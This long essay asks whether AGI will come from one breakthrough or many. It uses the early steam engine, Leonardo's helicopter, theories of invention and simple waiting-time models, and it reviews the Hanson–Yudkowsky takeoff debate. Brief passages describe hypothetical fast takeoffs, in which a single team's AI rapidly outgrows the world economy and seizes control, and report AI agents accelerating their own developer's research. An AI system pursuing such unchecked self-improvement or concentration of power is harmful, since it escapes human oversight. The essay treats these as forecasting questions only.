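# Steam engines, Leonardo's helicopter and AI: does a transformative technology need one breakthrough or many?

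## The question and why forecasters look to past inventions

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on the history of other technologies. Some technologies seem to have come from a single breakthrough, a new idea or method that makes possible what more work on the old methods would not have achieved at reasonable cost. Others, such as the early steam engine and Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, needed several, though the histories of these two were very different.

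In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, set up a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the Midlands. It worked, but it burned so much coal that it made sense in few places other than coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Engineers kept improving the engine for about a century, while mine and mill owners found uses for it. By the early 1800s steam engines drove factories, boats and the first locomotives.

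In the late 1480s Leonardo drew a machine with a large spiral sail on a vertical shaft, meant to rise by screwing itself into the air. It is recognisably a helicopter, but nobody could have made it fly, because muscle power was far too weak and a light enough engine was some 400 years away. A helicopter that could usefully carry a person came only in the twentieth century, and until then a better drawing would have been little more useful than the first.

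People use cases like the steam engine and Leonardo's helicopter to think about whether powerful AI will come from one idea or many. Powerful AI usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The answer affects when AGI might arrive, how much warning people would get, and how many of them would control it.

Tyler's *The number of insights before superintelligence* stated the problem early and plainly. (Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.) Tyler argues that if only a single theoretical breakthrough is missing, it could come at almost any time, and rapid change becomes more likely when it does. If the work is a long and complicated engineering effort, observers can estimate how long it will take from the progress so far, and its effects will probably spread over a longer period. Because Tyler expects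 the long effort, he advises researchers working in basements and garages to get hired by a large organisation.

For evidence he looks to other projects: powered flight, the atom bomb, space flight, printing, telephony, computers and the internet. He discusses only flight in detail. There, he says, a few basic principles and some insights about applying them came first, and a complex engineering project followed. (He says the key insight was that a wing lifts because its upper side is longer. This is a common mistake, since wings with identical upper and lower surfaces also fly, but it doesn't affect his division into phases.) If machine intelligence is like flight, the main insights may already be known, and the rest would be engineering. Those insights are that intelligence is an adaptive learning process and that a self-organising system of many simple computing parts can carry it out.

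Tyler gives the comparison only limited weight, because flight turned out to be a much easier problem and the problems people have solved may differ systematically from those still open. He also considers what he calls a "magic bullet". Much of the brain consists of enormous numbers of fairly simple cells, so a rough understanding of those cells and their connections might let engineers build an artificial cortex. He doubts that this would be enough, because the brain also has attention, emotions and several stages of memory, and because fields such as speech recognition had advanced slowly. He expects "a long hard slog", with each generation of machines competing against the one before.

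Parts of this look right in 2026. The leading AI systems do consist of huge numbers of simple adaptive units, and large companies build them. But Tyler assumes that a long effort will have gradual effects, when it can also have sudden ones. The helicopter took centuries of separate advances and was of almost no practical use until the last of them was in place.

### What the answer would change

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, the George Mason University economist explains how the timing of AGI depends on "lumpiness", the degree to which total progress in a field comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If AGI arrives all at once and the average wait is two centuries, every year, including the next, carries a 1-in-200 chance, which Hanson concedes is high enough to justify preparing now. If progress is less lumpy, the arrival date falls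 closer to the average and an early surprise is much less likely.

A single discovery with a 1-in-200 chance each year has about a 39% chance of arriving within a century. If a technology instead needs 20 discoveries that must come one after another, each with a 1-in-10 chance per year, the average wait is still 200 years, but the chance of having all 20 within a century is well under 1%. An observer can also see progress toward the 20 discoveries, and once ten have been made, the expected remaining wait has halved to 100 years. After a century without the single discovery, the expected remaining wait is still 200 years.

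This works only for an observer who knows roughly how many steps there are. Hanson likewise says that people with no idea how close they are will find the date nearly as random as before.

How much warning people get before AGI arrives, and who controls it, depend on the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff of years or decades soft, or slow, as in the glossary entry *AI Takeoff*, and a much faster one hard, or fast. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described both in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, people would see the change coming. They could test systems slightly below human ability and involve governments, but companies and states would have conflicting aims and nobody would be in charge. In a fast takeoff, most people would still think AGI was decades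 away when it arrived. Researchers would need to have their safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever had the first system would control what followed.

In an extreme scenario that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, one small team finds a powerful innovation in AI software design. Its system uses that innovation to find several more, and within days or months it outgrows the rest of the world economy. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Hanson thinks this scenario is unlikely and compares it to the plot of a super-villain comic. It requires an undiscovered innovation that is very powerful and that one team can keep secret for long enough. No team would gain that kind of lead from a long series of modest improvements spread over many firms.

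### Choosing what to compare AI with

AGI has never been developed, so forecasters have no past cases of it to count. Those who still want a numerical estimate choose a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them a base rate. Insurers do the same when they price a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers the same age.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson looked to the great accelerations in economic growth. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. World output under industry doubles about every 15 years. So growth sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. A third jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months (Hanson wrote a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply).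 He thought the most likely cause would be machines able to replace human labour. Two jumps are little evidence, and Hanson says that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, though he also thinks it foolish to ignore the patterns.

A bigger difficulty is that the forecaster chooses the class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained about this in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had grouped the expectation of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry, which did happen. Yudkowsky calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". The same complaint applies to the steam engine and the helicopter, since choosing one of them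 as the comparison largely determines the answer.

### The dispute from 2008 to 2021

People were already discussing the question in 1998, when a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, gave general relativity as an example of one big insight that is not just a lot of little ones. The best-known argument about it ran from June to December 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared.

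Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that an AI that could improve its own design would most likely either stall or accelerate very fast. He also thought that human evolution "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, as when a machine becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Hanson expected AI to improve through many small contributions from many people, as he thought most technologies had.

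Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson then wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that he thought the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. MIRI collected the exchange in a 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

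By 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was the main defender of gradual change. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat, which MIRI (2021) published that November. Yudkowsky objected, among other things, that a system built on 19 of 20 critical insights could have far less than 95% of the finished system's ability. The two were closer than the labels "gradual" and "fast" suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

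### Where it stands in 2026

The 2008 debaters argued about machines nobody knew how to build. The leading candidate now is the neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. It is made of many simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as the program learns from examples. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Large language models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that lets a model weigh each part of a text against the other parts. Developers then found they could improve transformers by making them bigger, which takes more data and more training compute, the total calculation used to train a model.

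Some people at the leading companies think they are most of the way to AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). In 2019, Hanson guessed that AGI would take at least a century. A percentage like Brockman's makes most sense if progress accumulates piece by piece. A system with most of the parts could still lack most of the ability if an essential part is missing.

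Others expect to need new ideas. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, has said that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes both views, but also reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. A 2026 report from AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, is less optimistic and describes scaling as hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bets that someone can find a new design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier designs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond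 mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission, though Altman suggested using AI to help look for the new design.

AI already does much of that looking. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, did less total work than its human researchers. By the company's September report, they were logging 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has responded to the acceleration by calling for a voluntary slowdown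 and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

Who supplies the ideas matters most for the number of breakthroughs. OpenAI asked its researchers where their ideas came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One took credit for the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence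 that people would keep their lead much longer.

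## What counts as one breakthrough, and what it means to need several

Whether an advance counts as a breakthrough depends on what it makes possible, so we have to name a goal before we can count breakthroughs. Around 1800, English coal mines used horses to pull wagons along rails. Engineers had a steam locomotive that could compete with those horses by 1812, when John Blenkinsop's machines began hauling coal near Leeds at about 2.5 miles per hour. A locomotive that could pull passengers at speed took another 17 years and required stronger rails and boilers that made more steam.

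In *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher (1955) identifies three main steps in the development of the locomotive. Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 was too heavy for its cast-iron rails. Timothy Hackworth's *Royal George* of 1826 hauled freight better than horses but was unsuitable for passengers. Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* of 1829 was the first to have all the essential features in a mature form. Usher refuses to call any one of these steps the invention of the locomotive, and complains that ordinary speech has no convenient word for an achievement spread over several steps.

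The count also depends on how finely one divides the work. In his earlier book, *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929), Usher describes the eleventh-century hand mill for grinding flour, which had two flat stones with grooves cut in them. He counts this simple-looking device as the product of a long series of inventions that took 1,200 to 1,500 years.

### How historians divide an invention

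The American sociologist Seabury Gilfillan thought that inventions had no natural units. He wrote in 1935 that an invention "is an evolution, rather than a series of creations", and elsewhere that important inventions grow by "petty accretions" (Ballandonne 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). His main example was the ship, which he thought had changed mostly through alterations too gradual to notice. If he was right, there is no definite answer to how many breakthroughs the ship needed.

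The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who exchanged letters with Gilfillan in the 1930s, thought that economies develop in "jerks or jumps". He did not want to explain gradual change, such as a small shop growing into a department store through countless adaptations. Gilfillan drew up a list for him of the 500 "socially most important inventions" since 1782. The list was never published, and Gilfillan suspected that this was because it did not support Schumpeter's theory of business cycles. Gilfillan believed that inventions had no clear boundaries, but he could still list them once he had a standard for choosing them, in this case social importance.

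Usher takes a position between these two. He separates acts of skill, which a trained person can perform at will, from acts of insight, which depend on circumstances nobody can arrange. Insights are numerous and mostly very small, and he calls the search for a single inventor "naïve". But inventors also combine many small insights into something that works, and he singles out a few "strategic inventions" that make the whole achievement possible. A reader of Usher could therefore reasonably count either a few strategic inventions or a very large number of insights in the same machine.

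He also sorts inventions by what they do for users. Primary inventions have not reached general commercial use. Secondary inventions open up a new practical use, and tertiary ones improve a device without extending its uses much. This is more useful to a forecaster than sorting by size, because a brilliant laboratory demonstration can be a primary invention and change nothing outside the laboratory for decades.

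In *The structure of invention*, the economist Brian Arthur describes invention as linking a need to a natural effect that might meet it, then finding parts that put the effect to work. Some of those parts raise problems of their own, which require further parts, and so on until existing technology can solve every remaining problem. *One Process*, an essay that takes up Arthur's ideas, uses the microprocessor as an example. Engineers made it by combining the integrated circuit with a known computer design. The integrated circuit itself came from combining transistor circuits with a way of printing them on silicon.

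On Arthur's view, the count also depends on the date. Engineers who already had integrated circuits and a computer design needed only one more combination to make the microprocessor, while an engineer in 1900 would first have needed many other inventions that built on one another. People who ask how many breakthroughs a future technology needs usually mean how many are still missing, and that number can be small even when the technology depends on a huge number of inventions in total.

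In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr tried to distinguish sharply between two kinds of invention. A macroinvention rests on a radical new idea without clear precedent, while a microinvention improves or adapts a technique already in use. Microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity. Mokyr thinks that they run into diminishing returns unless an occasional macroinvention gives people something new to improve, and that most macroinventions would never have become practical without the microinventions that followed. Counting only macroinventions as breakthroughs would give a small number.

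Gilfillan would have denied that any idea lacks precedent, and the test is hard to apply even to a famous case. Forrester (2006) quotes two historians on Newcomen's steam engine. H. W. Dickinson thought it was little more than a combination of known parts, while L. T. C. Rolt thought it was a staggering advance by one man. Both may be right, since the parts were largely known but Newcomen still spent 10 to 14 years getting them to work together.

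*One Process* uses data to challenge the dividing line between breakthroughs and smaller improvements. It ranks productivity improvements at glass-container factories by size. A few are large, many are small, and plenty fall in between, with no gap that would provide a natural cut-off for a breakthrough.

The essay then offers a simple model of how this could happen. One basic technology supports three others, each of which supports three more, and so on for four levels, making 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 technologies. An improvement to one technology also affects every technology that depends on it. If each technology is equally likely to be improved, 67.5% of improvements affect only one technology, 22.5% affect four, 7.5% affect 13, and the 2.5% made to the basic technology affect all 40. In this model, the people who make breakthroughs do the same kind of work as everyone else but happen to be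 improving something that many other technologies depend on.

The author admits that real improvements to a part don't spread by themselves to the products that use it, since somebody has to redesign each product, which often takes more invention. The factory data also come from a single industry. They bear less on Mokyr than they first seem to, because he sorts inventions by how new the idea is, while the essay measures how much difference they made, and a quite unprecedented idea can have a small effect. The essay does undermine the habit of picking out the biggest jumps on a chart of progress and calling those the breakthroughs.

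### When several people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus, oxygen, natural selection and the telephone. They found at least six claimants for the electric railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010). If so, the railway and the motor were the breakthroughs, and combining them adds little to the count of breakthroughs.

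The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that discoveries made by only one person are the "residual cases" that need a special explanation. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

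An idea can be big even if someone always comes up with it when the time comes. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many people, and of what ability, it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

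Suppose 50 groups are working separately on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the chance that two or more succeed is 72%. A later historian would probably find a multiple discovery and might well call it inevitable. But any particular group was very likely to fail, and if only one had been working on the problem, the chance of a solution would have been 5%. Merton had this in mind when he warned against trying to avoid "wasteful duplication" by funding only one team per problem.

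He had a similar view of genius. He thought that if a great scientist's discoveries had stayed unknown, other people would eventually have made them, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to replace that one scientist. Independent discovery therefore shows that an idea was within reach of those working on it, but not that the idea was small or that fewer people would have found it as soon.

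The entries in such a list can also represent different amounts of progress, even under one heading. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. Scientists may also have to discover an idea more than once before it changes what other scientists do. Merton notes that they have often published findings that everyone ignored until someone else rediscovered them years later.

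### Advances that are useful at once, and advances that are useful only together

On the multiple-breakthrough model, a major technology arrives only after several separate advances. This model covers both cumulative cases, such as the steam engine, where each advance is useful when it comes, and all-or-nothing cases, such as Leonardo's helicopter, where the technology has little or no use until all the advances are in place.

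The main practical difference is who pays for the next step. Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 cost little extra because a mine owner had already ordered the engine to work a hammer. After 1812 the collieries ran locomotives as part of their ordinary business, and engineers improved them there. Usher stresses that a new machine could pay for itself as long as it was no worse than the horses. Running it also showed engineers what to fix. Forrester points out that with steam engines generally, many of the problems later inventors solved became apparent only once people were using an earlier version.

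In an all-or-nothing case, no customer pays for the intermediate stages. Either patrons, governments or universities have to fund the work, or the missing parts have to be developed by people who want them for something else. Usher's example of the second route is clockmaking. Churches and rich buyers paid for clocks and watches with little regard to cost, and the craftsmen developed metalworking skills that heavy engineering later used. An enabling technology is an advance made elsewhere that a known design needs in order to work, as aircraft needed the light engine.

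Thomas Edison's electric lighting would have been nearly useless without all of its parts. According to Usher's 1929 book, Edison set out to create a complete system for lighting homes from a central power station, and recognised that this was a much larger task than inventing a lamp. A lamp is of little use in a house with no current, and a power station is a poor investment if nobody has lamps, so he worked on everything together.

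Many cases are mixed. The inventions behind the move from iron to steel were cumulative for the industry but nearly all-or-nothing for some of its members. In the mid-1850s Henry Bessemer announced a way to refine iron in about 20 minutes, where the existing process took eight to ten hours for a much smaller batch. Ironmasters who tried it often got brittle metal because their ores contained phosphorus. The open-hearth furnace, a second method, could handle some ores that Bessemer's converter could not. In 1878 the chemists Sidney Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that removed the phosphorus. Usher concludes that the industry needed all three inventions to move fully from iron to steel. Bessemer's process was useful on its own to anyone with the right ore, but the owner of a high-phosphorus ore field could do almost nothing with it until 1878.

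Steel also shows that a finished technology can contain parts it didn't require. A producer could deal with the phosphorus problem by using a new lining or buying different ore. Blenkinsop's locomotives moved by turning a toothed wheel against a toothed rail, but later locomotives did without this mechanism. A part is required only if nothing else available could have done its job. Historians find this hard to judge because they can see the solution people chose, but mostly can't see what people would have used instead. Generally, the more specific the description of a part, the more likely the part is to have a substitute. For example, a helicopter needs a light and powerful engine, but it doesn't need a particular kind.

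An all-or-nothing case can look like a single breakthrough even though it needed several, because everything changes when the last part arrives. Hanson raises this possibility in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, which discusses the few great accelerations in the history of life and the economy. He credits each acceleration to one final step because it was so quick, but adds that this step may have required several others first. He suggests that language and writing, which didn't noticeably speed up growth when they appeared, were important enabling factors but not enough on their own.

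### How the number changes the wait

A simple model shows how the number of breakthroughs needed affects timing. Suppose a breakthrough comes at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a year. The chance that it has arrived within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), where e is about 2.718. The average wait is 10 years, and the chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

Treating the wait as random makes sense for what Usher calls insight, but much less sense for skill. Usher describes the American engineer Frank Sprague, who signed contracts with fixed deadlines for two electric railway systems. Sprague missed both deadlines, but in Chicago he ran a preliminary test only a day late and a full test within two weeks of the deadline. He could promise dates because he had already made the main inventions and only engineering remained. Promising a date for the inventions themselves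 would have been foolish.

Now suppose that a technology needs five breakthroughs, and that researchers cannot start on one until they have the one before. The waits add up, so the average is 50 years. To finish within two years, researchers would need five successes in a period that brings 0.2 on average. The chance of that is

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2 + 0.2³/6 + 0.2⁴/24) ≈ 0.0000023,

or about 2 in a million.

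If separate teams can pursue all five in parallel, the wait is shorter, but still longer than the wait for one. With five searches running, the first success takes 2 years on average. With four searches left, the next takes another 2.5 years, then 3.3, then 5, and the last takes 10, for a total of 22.8 years. The chance that all five succeed within two years is 0.18 to the fifth power, or about 0.02%.

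In these comparisons, needing five breakthroughs also makes the average wait longer. To separate the effect of the number of breakthroughs from the effect of the longer wait, suppose each of the five in sequence takes only 2 years on average, so the average total is again 10 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | Average total wait | Chance of finishing within 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
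| One | 10 years | 10 years | 18% |
| Five in sequence | 10 years | 50 years | 0.0002% |
| Five in parallel | 10 years | 22.8 years | 0.02% |
| Five in sequence | 2 years | 10 years | 0.4% |

If the average wait stays at 10 years, needing five steps instead of one makes an early arrival about 50 times less likely. It also lowers the chance of waiting more than 20 years from 14% to 3%, and raises the chance that the technology arrives between year 5 and year 15 from 38% to 76%. This is why less lumpy progress makes the date easier to predict, as Hanson argued.

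The table also helps with deciding how finely to divide an invention. For forecasting, the advances to count are those that nobody can schedule. If someone has an idea one afternoon and a competent team then needs a year to build it, there is one wait of uncertain length, followed by a year of work. Describing the single breakthrough in the first row as five smaller ones would appear to cut the chance of early success from 18% to 0.4%, but the lower figure is right only if there really are five separate waits of uncertain length.

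### When nobody knows the number

Forecasters are usually unsure how many breakthroughs are missing, but each year that passes without the technology gives them some evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a technology needs one breakthrough or five in sequence, each arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year, and can see only whether the finished technology has arrived. The chance that it has not arrived after 30 years is e^(−3), or 5%, if one breakthrough is enough, and 82% if it takes five. After 30 years without it, the probability that one is enough therefore falls from 50% to about 6%. It would have fallen to 27% after 10 years and to 12.5% after 20.

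As years pass without success, the chance that the technology arrives within the next two years first falls and then rises. At the start, the forecaster should put it at 9%, nearly all of it from the possibility that a single breakthrough is enough. After 20 years of failure, that possibility is much less likely and the two-year chance is down to 4%. It then rises to 5% after 30 years and 8% after 50, because if the technology needs five breakthroughs, most of them have probably happened by then.

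However, the conclusion that one breakthrough was not enough assumes that the single breakthrough would have been no harder than each of the five. Suppose the forecaster's alternatives were five breakthroughs averaging 10 years each and one very hard breakthrough averaging 50 years. After 30 years without success, the probability of the single hard breakthrough falls only from 50% to 40%. So a long record of failure is good evidence against one easy breakthrough, but poor evidence about whether the obstacle is several moderately hard problems or one very hard one. Telling those apart requires intermediate results.

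### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes a constant rate, which is seldom realistic. Merton's argument implies that the rate depends on how many capable people are working on the problem, and that number can grow quickly once a field looks promising. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every ten years and the rate of breakthroughs rises in proportion. The median wait for five breakthroughs in sequence then drops from 47 years to 21. For a single breakthrough it drops only from 6.9 years to 5.7, because the search is usually over before the growth has made much difference. Growth in effort therefore matters most for the technologies that seem furthest away. In practice the rate would probably rise by less than this, since some of the new researchers would duplicate each other's work.

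Cumulative and all-or-nothing cases should also differ here. A technology that earns money at each stage tends to attract more researchers as it improves, so its later steps may come faster. One that is useless until the end can lose its researchers after a few disappointing years, and then the rate of breakthroughs falls towards zero. The model predicts the same wait for both if they need the same number of breakthroughs.

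The assumption that the breakthroughs are independent can also fail. The figure of 0.02% for five parallel breakthroughs comes from multiplying five separate chances. If all five depend on the same enabling technology, such as a faster chip, and would follow soon after it, they behave like one breakthrough, and the chance of getting all five is nearer 18%. That is about 900 times higher, so a forecaster who multiplies small probabilities needs a good reason to think that the steps have no common cause.

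Working on the problems in parallel saves time only when there are more people to do it. In the parallel case, five teams each work at full strength. If there is only enough talent for one team, and its members divide themselves among the five problems and move on to the remaining ones as each is solved, the average wait goes back to 50 years.

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone knows all the steps. Bessemer thought he had solved the problem of cheap steel, and was already licensing his process when he found that it failed if the iron contained phosphorus. The missing step was discovered only because other people tried the process on their own ores. People working on a technology that needs three breakthroughs can believe for years that it needs only one and some minor fixes.

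A list can also be too long, because some of its steps may have substitutes. If each of five steps in sequence has two independent routes, and each route would take 10 years on average, the average total wait falls from 50 years to 25. If researchers pursue five breakthroughs in parallel and any three are enough, the average wait is 7.8 years, compared with 10 years for one particular breakthrough that has no substitute.

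## The early steam engine: how many separate advances it took

Counting the advances behind the steam engine means going through the machines one at a time, because each worked to some extent but lacked something a later one had.

Steam can do work in two ways. Water expands about 1,700 times when it boils, so steam in a closed vessel pushes outwards. If the steam then cools, it turns back into water and leaves a partial vacuum, and the surrounding air, at a pressure of nearly 15 pounds per square inch, can push a piston or a column of water towards the empty space. The engines that drained British mines for most of the eighteenth century worked in this second way, using steam only to make a vacuum quickly.

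### Heat machines before 1690

Inventors in the ancient world already knew that heated air could push water and that the air would draw the water back as it cooled. In the third century BC, Philo of Byzantium heated the air in a sealed container until it pushed water up a tube into an open vessel. When the air cooled, the water came back. The historian Anton Howes traces a long line of machines that used these effects in *The origins of the steam engine*. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described temple doors that opened when someone lit a fire on an altar. The fire heated trapped air, which pushed water into a hanging bucket, and the weight of the bucket pulled the doors open. When the fire went out, the air contracted and drew the water back, and a counterweight closed the doors.

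Hero is better known for a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from it. It has no piston, does not use a vacuum, and produces only weak jets. Later designers, including Leonardo da Vinci, suggested pointing a jet of steam at a small wheel, but such machines could do only light work.

By 1606 the Spanish military engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had a stronger machine for draining mines. Mine water ran into a vessel, and steam from a boiler forced it up a pipe while a second vessel filled. The machine used only steam pressure. In 1615 the French engineer Salomon de Caus published a design for a solar fountain that also used cooling. Lenses focused sunlight on copper vessels that held air and some water, and the warm air pushed the water out through the fountain. In the evening the air cooled and contracted, which drew fresh water into the vessels from a cistern below.

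De Caus's fountain could complete only one cycle a day, and its suction was weak because it came mostly from cooling air. Dry air sealed in a vessel at 60°C and cooled to 15°C loses about 14% of its pressure, enough to draw water up about 1.4 metres. Water vapour in the vessels would have added to this. Steam cooled from 100°C to 50°C in a closed vessel loses nearly 90% of its pressure.

In the late 1630s the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff tried to raise water on a much larger scale at Vauxhall, near London. Nobody has found full details of his machine, but in 1653 the French priest Jean François described what seems to be the same one. Steam filled a raised vessel and drove the air out through a vent. The operator then closed the vent, the steam condensed as the vessel cooled, and water rose into it from below. François suggested using it to supply kitchens, but Kalthoff wanted to drain mines,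 and found that suction stopped working above about 34 feet (10 metres). A better vacuum would not have helped, because air pressure can support a column of water only about that high.

### Savery's pump and Newcomen's engine

In 1698 the English inventor Thomas Savery patented a pump that combined suction with the push of steam. The operator let steam into a metal vessel, shut the tap and poured cold water over the outside. As the steam condensed, water rose into the vessel from below. The operator then let in more steam, which forced the water up a second pipe. In practice the suction could raise water 20 to 30 feet (about 6 to 9 metres). Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, calculates that a pump Savery put up in London in about 1702 to attract buyers delivered slightly less than one horsepower. It drew water up 16 feet and pushed it another 42 feet.

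Savery's demonstration pump needed steam at 18 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Pushing water out of a deep mine required a much higher pressure, and metalworkers of the time could not make boilers that held high pressures safely. Someone also had to install and tend the whole apparatus underground, within 9 metres of the water. Much of the steam was wasted because it met a cold vessel and cold water at every stroke.

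Howes thinks that Savery's pump probably never drained a mine, although Savery called it "the miner's friend". Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, says it had very limited use in mines. People also bought it to supply water to large houses and fountains, and later to lift water onto waterwheels that drove factory machinery. It was cheaper to install than its rivals at sizes below about 4 to 6 horsepower, and a Manchester millwright was still making improved versions at the end of the eighteenth century.

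In 1690, the French experimenter Denis Papin described an apparatus that used steam to lift a piston. A little water lay beneath the piston at the bottom of an upright cylinder. A fire outside boiled the water, the steam lifted the piston, and a catch held it at the top. Once the cylinder cooled and the steam condensed, Papin released the catch, and air pressure pushed the piston down hard enough to raise a weight over a pulley. But the machine could not repeat its stroke by itself, and Papin complained that he could not find a workshop able to make large cylinders.

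Newcomen's engine of 1712 made steam in a separate boiler, so the fire never had to go out. A chain joined the piston to one end of a large rocking beam, and the pump rods hung from the other end. The engine then worked as follows:

1. The weight of the pump rods pulled the piston up, while steam at about the pressure of the air filled the cylinder beneath it.
2. A valve shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder and condensed what was there.
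3. The air pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rods and the water.
4. Fresh steam blew the leftover water and air out of the cylinder, and the cycle began again. The moving beam opened and closed the valves.

This arrangement avoided the limit on suction. The vacuum was in a cylinder at the surface, where the air pushed on the piston instead of on the mine water, and the rods could reach the bottom of the mine. The steam pressure was too low to burst anything. No workshop could bore a large cylinder accurately enough to make it airtight, so Newcomen sealed the piston with a leather disc and a layer of water.

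According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, the 1712 engine had a cylinder 21 inches across and made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 imperial gallons of water by 153 feet. Ten gallons weigh 100 pounds, so the engine did 100 × 153 × 12 = 183,600 foot-pounds of work a minute. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so its power was about 5.5 horsepower. Carr gets 4.6 because he uses the smaller US gallon. England had gallons of several sizes in 1712, so the figure is a little uncertain. Against a perfect vacuum, the air would have pressed on a piston of that size with a force of about 5,100 pounds, but Newcomen engines usually achieved less than half of that.

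Newcomen's engine was better than Savery's pump because it could drain a deep mine and seldom broke down, but it did not save coal. The engineer John Smeaton collected figures for 15 Newcomen engines around 1770, and Carr calculates from them that the average engine turned about 0.8% of the energy in its coal into raised water. Carr gets the same figure for a Savery pump that Smeaton tested.

### Whether the engine needed science

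The usual account presents Newcomen's engine as applied physics. In 1644 the Italian scientist Evangelista Torricelli found that mercury in a tube always fell to the same height, whatever the size of the empty space above it, and concluded that the weight of the air was holding it up. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke, in Germany, pumped the air out from under a piston and used the pressure of the atmosphere to lift heavy weights. Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke worked on better air pumps. Christiaan Huygens and Papin tried to empty a cylinder by exploding gunpowder in it, and Papin then turned to steam. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, accepts this sequence and points out that Newcomen's engine closely resembles Guericke's apparatus, with a beam in place of the pulleys and a pump in place of the weights.

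Howes's history complicates this account, because inventors were using air pressure long before anyone understood it. De Caus published his fountain 29 years before Torricelli's experiment, and he thought the water rose because nature would not allow a vacuum. Histories often show another of his devices, in which steam pushes water out of a copper sphere (for example, Scientific American, 1963). A reader who knows only that device would not guess that de Caus had also used suction.

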